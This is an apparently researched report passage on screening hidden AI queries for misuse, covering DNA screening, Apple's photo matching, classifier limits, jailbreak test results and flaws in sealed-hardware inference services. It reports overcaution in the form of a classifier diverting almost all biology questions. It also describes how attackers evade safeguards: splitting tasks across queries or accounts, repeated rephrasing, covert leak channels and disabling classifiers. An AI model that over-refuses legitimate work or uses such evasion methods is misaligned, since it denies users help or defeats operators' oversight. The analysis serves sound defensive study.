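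SecureDNA also allows legitimate orders for listed sequences. A biosafety officer can issue a qualified customer an exemption token that lets them order certain dangerous sequences. The match shows only that the sequence is on the list, and a person decides who has good reason to order it.

The system works in nearly real time. Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in the protocol surrounding its cryptography, though they did not break the cryptography itself. The keyservers and the database could not reliably identify the synthesizer they were communicating with. If an honest synthesizer connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could impersonate the synthesizer, get around the query limits, and test many more guesses about the list. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed this with a protocol Sherman and colleagues had proposed.

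SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that the secrecy of the list was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy matters more for newly discovered hazards and for the variants of known hazards that the list includes. Sherman and colleagues still considered secrecy an important goal, but noted that the system could be much simpler without it. An AI company would face the same choice. A list of working stolen passwords is certainly worth hiding, but a list of published malware may not be.

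Companies have begun to build SecureDNA into their products. Asimov's *Secure DNA*, for example, explains how to use it within the company's DNA design platform. But screening of any kind is still far from universal. RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening.

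A US policy issued on November 5, 2026 may increase its use. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Laboratory machines that make DNA must also run only jobs that a verified tool has authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded buyers.

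### Matching photographs so that only the server learns the result

In August 2021 Apple announced a design for finding known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos without learning about anyone's other pictures. The server, not the user, would learn about matches. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops a photo. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes NeuralHash, a hash designed to give the same number for cropped, resized or black-and-white versions of a picture.

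Each phone would hold an unreadable copy of the list. When it uploaded a photo, it would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the photo's hash and a version of the image, such as a low-resolution copy. Apple could open the voucher only if the photo matched an entry on the list, and the phone could not determine whether there was a match.

A simplified version modulo 23 shows how this is possible. The phone has the scrambled list entry 12, which the server made with its key 5. The phone picks a random exponent, 3, and locks the voucher with 12³, which is 3 modulo 23. It also raises the photo's hash to the power 3 and sends the result. If the hash is 4, the server receives 18, raises it to the power 5 and gets 3, which unlocks the voucher. If the hash is 2, the server receives 8 and gets 16, which does not unlock it. Without the key, the phone cannot determine that 12 came from 4,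 so it cannot predict whether the voucher will unlock.

Apple could not open even a matching voucher until the account had about 30 matches, because each match would give Apple only one share of another key. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches in accounts below the threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the matching images before disabling the account and reporting it to a child safety organization.

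The threshold was meant to protect people from false matches. In its security review of the design, Apple (2021) reported three false matches among 100 million ordinary photographs. It cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photos would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than 1 in 10³².

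Such a threshold makes sense for detecting people who collect many illegal images. It would work less well for an AI host, because a single answer may be enough to help an attacker. Waiting for 30 matches would make false accusations extremely rare, but the host would already have answered the first 29 matching queries.

Apple's design also relied on the phone's software to hash the real photo. An AI host using the same design would still need a proof connecting the hash to the encrypted query, as in the middlebox designs.

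Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023), Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company saw no practical way to carry out the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. One concern was that the system could create demand for searches of other kinds of content.

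### Checking what is on the list

Users of a private matching system cannot read the list, so they cannot see whether somebody has added a political leaflet or the name of a company that a bank plans to buy. Apple proposed to include only hashes supplied independently by at least two child safety organizations in countries with different governments. It would publish a fingerprint of the list with each version of its software, and users could compare it with the fingerprint on their phones. Outside auditors could confirm that the list contained only entries that the organizations had in common.

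*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols that work with existing matching systems and give the public more ways to check them. One certifies that outside groups have approved the list. Another proves that a particular lawful item is not on the list, without revealing the rest. A third ensures that users eventually learn of any false match, so an operator cannot forever hide that it has looked at an innocent person's picture.

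Certification would probably be the most useful option for a bank. A proof that a particular item is absent from the list works well for a well-known photograph, but a bank could hardly request one about a secret merger if it had to name the target. With an ordinary OPRF, the bank could check privately by running the company's name through the protocol and looking for the result on the scrambled list. But an attacker could use the same method to test whether a string is on the host's list. Apple's design prevented this by hiding the result from the user, so outsiders needed another way to inspect the list.

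Scheffler and colleagues note that technology cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software. An outside group can certify a bad entry by mistake or under government pressure.

### What a list can and cannot catch

Matching could work for AI queries when the dangerous part is a known string. Security teams already exchange lists of such strings. CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a format for confidential lists of search terms and financial details that lets investigators detect an item without seeing the list in plain text. An AI host could use private matching to look for known malicious code, the genetic sequences of listed pathogens, or leaked passwords and access keys. A query full of another company's credentials may come from an intruder.

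This check requires little computation. The bank's 200 kilobytes of source code contain nearly 200,000 overlapping pieces of 30 characters. Checking them all with an OPRF takes the bank two exponentiations per piece and the server one. If one processor core did 10,000 exponentiations per second, the bank would need about 40 seconds and the server about 20. At 32 bytes per piece, each side would send about 6.4 megabytes. These estimates don't include proving that the bank checked the same code it sent to the model.

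The host also learns little from a match about why the string is there. A bank's analyst may paste in malicious code found on the bank's server and ask what it does. As with DNA orders, the host would need a way to exempt users who have a good reason to handle listed items.

Rewording is a much bigger problem. "How do I get into my house without a key?" and "I'm locked out at home, what can I do?" ask for nearly the same help but share almost no words, so an exact match on one will miss the other. The host cannot solve this by listing every version, because a ten-word sentence with three choices for each word has 59,049 versions, not counting changes in word order or translations.

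NeuralHash can recognise a cropped photo because most of the picture is still there. For text, the nearest equivalent is to compare embeddings, which tend to be similar for passages with similar meanings, and to flag any query close enough to a listed one. This method is again a classifier, since it relies on a neural network to produce the embeddings and a person to set the similarity threshold, and it can flag harmless queries or miss harmful ones. Running it on hidden text requires FHE, MPC or another of the more computationally demanding tools.

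Even DNA screening faces a version of this problem. Researchers led by Microsoft found in 2025 that proteins redesigned with AI could escape sequence-based screening. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that they worked with four providers to fill the gaps before publication. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found the repaired tools effective but called for additional approaches.

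The bank's question about its payment software would pass any list of known threats, because the flaw is new and the code is private.

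## Why "benign" is not a correctness check

The host therefore needs a classifier rather than a list to screen the bank's question. The tools described so far can show that a classifier S accepted a hidden query, but not that S was right to accept it. A better classifier would only partly solve that problem.

### Relations and judgements

Delegated computation checks a relation R(*x*, *y*), a rule that settles whether an answer *y* is correct for an input *x*. If a client asks a server to factor 8,051, the rule is that the answer must be two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The server answers 83 and 97, and the client multiplies them. Client and server agree on this rule before the protocol starts, and anyone who applies it gets the same result, regardless of why the client wants the factors or what it asked the day before.

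"Benign" has no agreed rule of this kind. Whether a query is harmless depends on who is asking and why, what the model answers, and what else the same person has asked. Some of this could be included in *x*, since a host can track accounts and earlier queries. The user's purpose can't, because users can type any purpose and no computation can compare it with what they intend.

The host can instead require that S(*q*) = accept, which has a definite answer, but a proof of this doesn't show that S was right to accept the query. If S wrongly accepts one dangerous query in 20, the sender of that query can pass the check with a genuine proof.

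S can mislead the host for four reasons, and a remedy for one does little about the others.

### No complete specification

Before training a classifier, a developer has to decide what it should block. Anthropic records these decisions in a "constitution", a set of rules that separates allowed from blocked content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a large change to these rules. At launch, Claude Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. This reduced diverted biology queries by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. However, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model still wouldn't explain human reproduction.

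Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its other models. A classifier can therefore reject a harmless question and still be working as its developer intended.

The rules for cybersecurity have changed too. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the newer model may look for software vulnerabilities but may not develop exploits (working attacks). The earlier safeguards restricted the search for vulnerabilities as well. The bank asks whether an intruder could exploit the flaw, and how. The new rules seem to allow some of that analysis, but a detailed answer to "how" could count as an exploit. An old classifier and a new one could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same text, and the bank could produce a valid proof of either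 one.

Incomplete rules can still work well in clear cases. Anthropic defines prohibited cybersecurity uses as activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and few people would object to blocking those. Most disagreements are about less clear requests. More detailed rules can settle many of these disagreements, as the revised biology rules did, but only where the text contains enough information to apply the rule.

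### Dual use

Often the text of a request does not contain enough information to judge whether it is benign, because the same request can serve a defender and an attacker. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can ask the same question about opening a door without a key. In biology, Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists also developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

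Suppose 1,000 people send the same text, and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that reads only the text must give them all the same verdict. If it accepts, it is wrong about ten people, and if it rejects, it is wrong about 990. More training cannot get it below ten errors because the text is the same for both groups. In general, if a fraction *p* of the senders mean harm, the lowest possible error rate on that text is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

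The policy with the lowest error rate may not be the best one. In this example, rejecting the text is better if serving one attacker does more harm than refusing 99 honest people. That may well be true of biological weapons, which helps explain why Anthropic initially blocked so much biology, but it is less likely to be true of a question about a door lock.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use, and benign. The high-risk dual-use category includes exploiting vulnerabilities, which defenders do to test their own systems. The categories depend on how people usually use a kind of help, so they cannot establish what a particular user will do with it.

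Information about the user can help with screening. Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is generally available and has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5.1, which is available only to people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. If vetting reduced the share of harmful senders from 1% to 0.01%, accepting the text from 10,000 vetted users would help only one attacker on average.

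Cryptography suits this remedy well. The developer could sign a digital credential for each vetted organization, and the bank could prove in zero knowledge that it holds one, without identifying itself. Both sides can fix in advance the relation to be proved, namely that the sender holds a valid credential. But the proof would not reveal what a particular employee intends, and someone who stole the credential could produce an equally valid proof.

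### Harm spread over many queries

A thief planning to steal a statue might ask a model when a museum closes, which nearby streets are one-way, and how much a bronze figure of a certain size weighs. Tourists, delivery drivers and art students ask the same questions. A perfect classifier that judged each question separately would correctly accept all three, because each answer is harmless without the others.

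*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures how much attackers gain by splitting up a harmful task. Its simulated attacker can use a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them. The test questions are too difficult for the weak model, and the strong model consistently refuses them when asked directly. Splitting the task gave the attacker more help than earlier methods did, and detectors that checked prompts one at a time tended to miss it. Many existing defences also had difficulty detecting the pattern, but new ones that tracked all of a user's queries showed promise.

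A classifier can take a whole history as its input, and S(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) is as well defined as S(*q*). The host could keep the commitments to an account's earlier queries and require each new proof to cover all of them, so that the user could not leave any out. However, the work would grow quickly, and for 1,000 queries of equal length, the user's software would have to prove the classifier's run on 500,500 queries' worth of text instead of 1,000. Covering only the last 50 queries each time would reduce this to about 49,000, but an attacker could then wait until the earlier questions dropped out of the window.

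An attacker can also divide the questions among several accounts or several companies' models. In the benchmark, the attacker does part of the work on the weak model, so the strong model's host would not see that part even if it read every query it received. Anthropic and OpenAI have designed systems that look for misuse across linked queries, but a host can link only the queries it receives.

### Users who adapt

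A server cannot change the value of F(*x*), but a user who wants a different verdict can change the query and try again.

Soundness holds against every realistic attacker, whereas a classifier's detection rate is an average over a particular collection of test queries. If S catches 95% of the dangerous queries in that collection, an attacker will look for queries like the 5% it misses.

If each rephrasing had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker would have a 51% chance of success within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker may need many more if they keep making the same mistake, or fewer if they learn from each rejection.

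Developers adapt as well. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the US government imposed export controls after a jailbreak of Fable 5. When the model returned in July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is strong evidence that the classifier can stop that technique, but much weaker evidence that it can stop new ones.

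Getting around a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two methods that attackers use to disguise requests. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. But because the methods' effects differed so much, the paper warns that attackers could probably find others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

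### What theory rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in computability theory, as proof that screening is impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a certain number. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. No classifier could therefore answer every such question correctly about code that users paste into their queries.

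The theorem rules out much less than it may seem to. A classifier can still be right about most programs people write and reject those it is unsure about. The host can also find out what a program does with a given input in its first million steps by running it. The theorem does not concern people's intentions, so it does not explain why the same text can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

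Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell all dangerous prompts from harmless ones. This applies equally to filters that read plain text. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. They acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and the theorem does not predict how often an ordinary classifier will fail on an ordinary model.

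Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe, but some of the newest classifiers do have that access.

### How well current classifiers work

Anthropic's first published system of this kind used one classifier to screen the prompt and another to screen the response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The system also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

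Cunningham and colleagues compared a similar system with three newer ones. Testers tried to find a single method that would make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five questions and the answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's.

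| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary queries refused | Computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

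The last column compares the classifiers with each other, not with the model they protect. If the separate classifiers still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the classifier that reads the whole exchange would add about 36%, and the newest system would add less than 1%.

The newest system needs so little computation because its first stage is a linear probe. While a language model writes an answer, it computes a long list of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score. For a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights.

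In a test on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to a larger classifier as suspicious, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the queries it received. This stage combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's, which works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Testers of the newest system found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and it took them about 30 hours. They were looking for a method that worked on most of the questions, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that the system misses only one dangerous query in 198,000.

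The apparent improvement in security is also uncertain. If the newest system were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, and the attempts were independent, testers would still have found at most one jailbreak about 48% of the time. Even at the vulnerability rate of the oldest system in the table, the chance would be about 12%. The reduction in computing is much better established. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts working outside the main test broke the two-stage cascade with jailbreaks that worked on all kinds of target questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

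A test on about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts measures detection more directly. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, roughly 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past a probe. The people who wrote these attempts were not trying to beat that probe, so a determined attacker might do better.

These results do not cover the bank's question, which is about cybersecurity. SC Media reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards also begin with a probe, and that Anthropic considers them extremely difficult but not impossible to break. The model's launch also showed how much refusal rates depend on where a developer sets the boundary. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, Anthropic's early figure was that fewer than 5% of sessions were diverted to another model. That is not directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain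 many queries and the new model's safeguards covered more subjects. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool.

The success of probes is a reason to prefer FHE or sealed hardware to zero-knowledge proofs. To prove a probe's result in zero knowledge, the user would have to run the frontier model, whose weights the developer keeps secret. FHE and sealed hardware already run the model on the hidden query, so a probe fits into them more naturally. They can also screen the response, which does not yet exist when the user makes a proof about the prompt.

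### When misuse is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if very few queries are harmful. Suppose a host receives a billion queries, of which one in a million is harmful. The classifier detects 95% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

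Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. If each flag came from a different account and the host suspended every flagged account, it would suspend more than 1,000 innocent users for every guilty one. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest system flagged, would still leave more than 500 false alarms for each true one. To make half of the flags correct, the host would have to reduce false alarms to about one in a million harmless queries without missing more of the harmful ones.

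In this example, one in a million queries is harmful before screening, compared with about one in 20 million among those S accepts. A valid proof that S accepted a query therefore lowers the probability that it is harmful by a factor of about 20. This reduction depends mainly on the detection rate, so it would be much smaller against attackers who had learned to evade S. If they got half of their queries through, an "accept" verdict would only about halve the probability that a query is harmful.

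The host could still falsely accuse users even if it waited for several flags from the same account, as Apple planned to do with photographs, because false alarms about queries are not spread evenly across users. A virologist or a security tester may set off the classifier every day because their ordinary work resembles misuse. The classifier may also miss every query from an attacker who has found a reliable jailbreak.

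Reviewing the text of flagged queries helps much more. If reviewers read every flagged query, clear 99.9% of the false alarms and confirm 95% of the real cases, about 1,000 false flags and 900 true ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. At two minutes per query, the review would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people. A host could use a more accurate classifier for most of the review and leave the hardest cases to people.

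### What changes when the query is hidden

Most of these problems affect ordinary screening just as much. A host that reads the bank's query still does not know the employee's purpose, and it will face just as many false alarms. A trained classifier is a fixed function, even if its developers' idea of harm was vague. Its weights and threshold do not change between training runs, so cryptography can certify its verdict as rigorously as it can certify a matrix multiplication. A host that already relies on S to screen plain text has no reason to trust the same verdict less because it comes with a proof.

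This reply is correct but incomplete. Secrecy itself adds no classification errors if the host runs the same classifier on the same text. In practice, the extra computation that proofs and encryption require may force the host to use a smaller or less exact classifier, which would add errors. Even without these added errors, the host could no longer find and correct S's mistakes.

One loss is human review. Anthropic reports that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Many of its customers want their own staff to review flags because those staff are already trained and cleared to see the material. That keeps the text confidential, but the host then has to rely on the customer's judgement, which is a problem if the customer is the attacker.

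Hidden queries also make investigation harder. A host that has kept its logs can respond to a flag by reading the surrounding messages, or to a report of a cyberattack by searching for queries that mention the victim's software. When the queries are hidden, the host can still ask the customer for an explanation, but it has no text to compare the explanation with. It also cannot review the queries that S accepted to find out what S missed.

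The effect on retraining is harder to judge. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists catching new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms among Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping traffic. But a developer can do much of this work without reading its customers' queries. Anthropic credits rewritten rules, expert comments and new training data based on those rules for its improved biology classifier, and paid testers can supply examples of jailbreaks. A host could measure how often S flags hidden queries by counting the verdicts, but someone would have to read at least a sample of the queries to learn how many of those flags were right.

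Voluntary reports would give the host a biased sample. If S rejects a bank's harmless query, the bank has reason to complain and may agree to show the host the text, but an attacker whose query S accepts will keep quiet. A developer that retrained S only on the cases users chose to reveal would see many of S's false alarms and almost none of its misses, so each new version would tend to accept more queries, including more dangerous ones.

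## Screening inside sealed hardware

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), an ordinary classifier or a frontier model can read the query and run at nearly full speed. But the bank has to rely on the chip to keep the host out and on the software to do only what it should.

The host owns the machine, but another company usually makes the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. The bank has to trust AMD, Intel or Nvidia, but it doesn't have to trust the host as much.

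### One request from start to finish

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers private inference but has no component for misuse screening. With a classifier added, the system would handle a request as follows.

1. The host loads the software into the TEE, and the processor takes fingerprints of the code. The software creates a public key and a private key, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
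2. The bank's computer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a document that covers the fingerprints, the public key and the random number.
3. The bank's computer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the fingerprints match the published software, and that the random number is the one it sent.
4. The bank's computer encrypts the query so that only the holder of the private key can open it. The host's other machines pass the encrypted text along without being able to read it.
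5. The software in the TEE decrypts the query and gives the same text to the classifier and the model.
6. If the classifier accepts the exchange, the software encrypts the response for the bank. It sends the host the verdict and deletes the text.

The signed document has to cover the public key. Otherwise the host could show the bank a genuine document from a properly sealed machine, supply a key of its own, and read whatever the bank sent.

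The developer can protect its weights in a similar way. In the reference design, the developer stores them encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to software with the right attestation. The developer could deliver the classifier's weights the same way, so an attacker would have no copy to experiment on.

### What attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that a processor certified by the chip maker loaded software with certain fingerprints and that this software controls a certain key. The bank needs other evidence for anything else it wants to know.

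A fingerprint is only a number, so someone has to connect it to source code that people can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to do this with a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. One party publishes the program, and the others compile their own copies and compare them with the published one. Without this check, whoever compiles the program could add a few lines that copy out the prompts.

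Code written in good faith can still have flaws, and it may use data that the processor never measured. The security company Trail of Bits found both problems when it audited Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system read its configuration files after taking the fingerprints. A dishonest employee could have used a setting in those files to load extra code that recorded every message, without invalidating the attestation.

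Another flaw would have let the host add a fake device to the tables that list the hardware for the operating system, and use it to read protected memory. A third was that the attestation did not include a random number from the user, so anyone who broke into one TEE once could have replayed its attestation indefinitely and impersonated it from anywhere in the world. Meta fixed all three before launch. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partly, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed.

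Hardware can also pass attestation when it is no longer safe. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable platforms in 2022 still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed their flaws. The bank's software must therefore set its own minimum version for the chip's firmware. It must also read the version from the chip maker's certificate, because compromised firmware can report a false version, as Trail of Bits pointed out to Meta.

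Attestation also does not show that the host receives only a verdict. If each report to the host contains a one-bit verdict and a random-looking 128-bit reference number, a dishonest program could encrypt 16 characters of the query and send them as the reference number, and nobody watching the traffic could tell. It could also leak information by slightly delaying some responses. To rule out these leaks, the bank or an auditor it trusts has to read the code that produces the output.

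Attestation can confirm that the classifier S is the version an auditor approved, but not that its verdict on the bank's query is right.

### How well it meets the five requirements

Sealed hardware is most useful for ensuring that the model receives the same query that the classifier screened. One program holds the text and gives it to both the classifier and the model, so the user doesn't need to prove that two encrypted copies match. The program can also screen the response and any web pages that an agent opens, which a proof made in advance cannot cover. If the classifier and the model run on different machines, each has to check the other's attestation before passing on any text.

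Users cannot get a query approved by misreporting the classifier's verdict, because the classifier runs on the host's hardware. They would have to fool the classifier or break into the TEE.

The host may learn more than the verdict, depending on the code and on what an observer can infer from outside. The security company NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing data from phones on sealed servers, at Google's request. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the system did not pad its messages, so an observer could work out the length of each request and response. In a screening system, this could reveal the verdict to anyone on the network, because a refusal is often much shorter than an answer. Padding every message to one of a few standard lengths would reduce the leak.

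The sealed hardware can run the same classifier that the host would use on plain text, including a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Patterns across many queries are harder to detect. Meta's system keeps nothing after a request, and the user's device sends the conversation so far with each new message, so a classifier in such a system can read the current conversation but not earlier ones. The software could save an encrypted history for each account, but a single flaw might then expose weeks of the bank's queries.

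Sealed hardware slows inference mainly because data must be encrypted as it moves between the central processor and the graphics processor. In 2024 Phala, a company that sells inference in TEEs, helped to measure this on Nvidia's H100. The slowdown was under 7% for most typical language model queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. If a host also used a cascade like Anthropic's newest, which probably adds less than 1%, the total would be at most about 8%, whereas encrypted inference is slower by a factor of roughly 10,000.

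The largest models may add more, because they need many processors working together. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, the memory of 13 H100s. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that the fast links between H100s are not encrypted. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors can encrypt theirs.

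### Where the published designs put the screen

In Google's system, a request first reaches a sealed server at the edge, and a second sealed server chooses which of Google's own AI chips will process it. The answer then passes through the "AI Safety Modules", sealed servers that check whether it complies with Google's policies and whether it contains copyrighted material. Anderson and colleagues describe this step as a filter and don't mention any report to Google about who triggered it.

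Such a report would be hard to act on anyway, because Google separates users' identities from their requests. A phone obtains an anonymous token from one server and presents it to another, and outside companies relay the traffic to hide the phone's internet address. Google can limit how many requests a phone makes, but it cannot link one prompt to the next. This protects users from an insider who wants to target one person, but it also prevents Google from noticing that one account has sent hundreds of variations of a dangerous question.

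Outsiders can verify only part of Google's design. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger and lets auditors examine the code. But an internal Google service checks the attestations, and phones trust a key that Google controls. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations but had not yet done so.

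NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the project and concluded that users would have strong protection against rogue employees. Google itself could still expose the data, for example by authorizing a modified server that sent copies elsewhere. Google also designs the AI chips, so the same company runs and secures that part of the system. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since whoever builds the hardware could always add a hidden way for data to leave.

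Meta runs classifiers inside its sealed machines and tries to prevent itself from seeing their output. In its white paper, Meta promises that neither it nor WhatsApp can observe anything that would reveal this output, including the amount of traffic between the main service and the classifiers. The components Meta records in a log held by Cloudflare, a network company, include the thresholds for "integrity checks", Meta's usual term for enforcing its content rules.

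If the design works, Meta cannot use a secret classifier to learn which users are discussing a merger, but it also cannot detect that someone keeps asking for help with a weapon. This limitation may be acceptable for summarizing messages, which is what Meta built the system to do. Meta has since extended the system to Incognito Chat, a private mode for its chatbot that *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes as text-only.

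Eligible researchers can inspect Meta's programs and run them in conditions close to real use, but the models and their standing instructions stay private. An outsider can therefore check where a classifier's output goes, but not what the classifier looks for. Meta filters text logs through a list of approved messages, and the filter is part of the attested software. Meta exports numerical counters without filtering them inside the TEE, because it considers them free of user data and reviews them beforehand. A counter of flagged queries would seem harmless, but a host that read it after every request would learn whether each query was flagged.

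Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* mentions that Apple, like Google and Meta, aims to prevent its own staff from seeing users' requests. Apple publishes the servers' software so that researchers can examine it, and its devices refuse to send data to a server whose software is missing from the public log. Apple's original 2024 description of the system focused on privacy and did not describe a misuse screen.

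Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask for the most openness about code. They want all parties to be able to audit the program inside the TEE, so the program should contain no secrets and load the developer's encrypted weights as data. The bank could then read the whole program without learning anything about the model. A screen built this way could keep its classifier secret while making the code for the verdict channel open, which is probably the best available compromise between the bank's interests and the developer's.

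None of these designs, as published, gives the host a verdict it can link to an account and act on. OpenAI and Anthropic took up that problem in 2026.

### What failed in November 2026

Phala was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped after the test with fake secrets in prompts. Even though Phala runs models only in TEEs, Miller thinks that a properly used TEE would have stopped the attack. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

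The business consequences were immediate. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after November 11.

At another host, NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the sealed part. NEAR AI serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a control function for updating a model's weights. That function can run code contained in the data it receives, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach the control functions. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used the two flaws to run malicious code.

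The hardware kept the machine's owner out, but the attacker got in through the software. This kind of attack threatens screening as well as privacy. Someone who can run code alongside a classifier may be able to disable it or make it accept every query, while the attestation still shows the approved software loaded at startup.

NEAR AI's code was open to inspection. The software company teemoon noted in August that the control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them, but it missed the two flaws that made this weakness exploitable. Miller describes a similar oversight at Venice, a reseller of private inference. Venice's servers handle the key that encrypts the answers, so an insider could substitute another key and read them. Four volunteer reviews of the relevant code since March, including Miller's own, had missed this.

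Miller found only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that all three companies' systems depend on. Miller also knew of no private inference company that paid outsiders to report flaws in the software. The audits of Google's and Meta's systems suggest that even well-funded teams need outside help finding flaws.

### Attacks on the hardware

Some attacks on the chip itself are side-channel attacks, in which a program elsewhere on the machine infers secrets from their effects on shared parts of the processor, such as how long a memory access takes. According to Meta's white paper, AMD's guarantees for its TEE technology exclude important attacks of this kind, so the software has to defend against them. Other attacks exploit flaws in the chip's firmware, which the chip maker can usually repair with an update.

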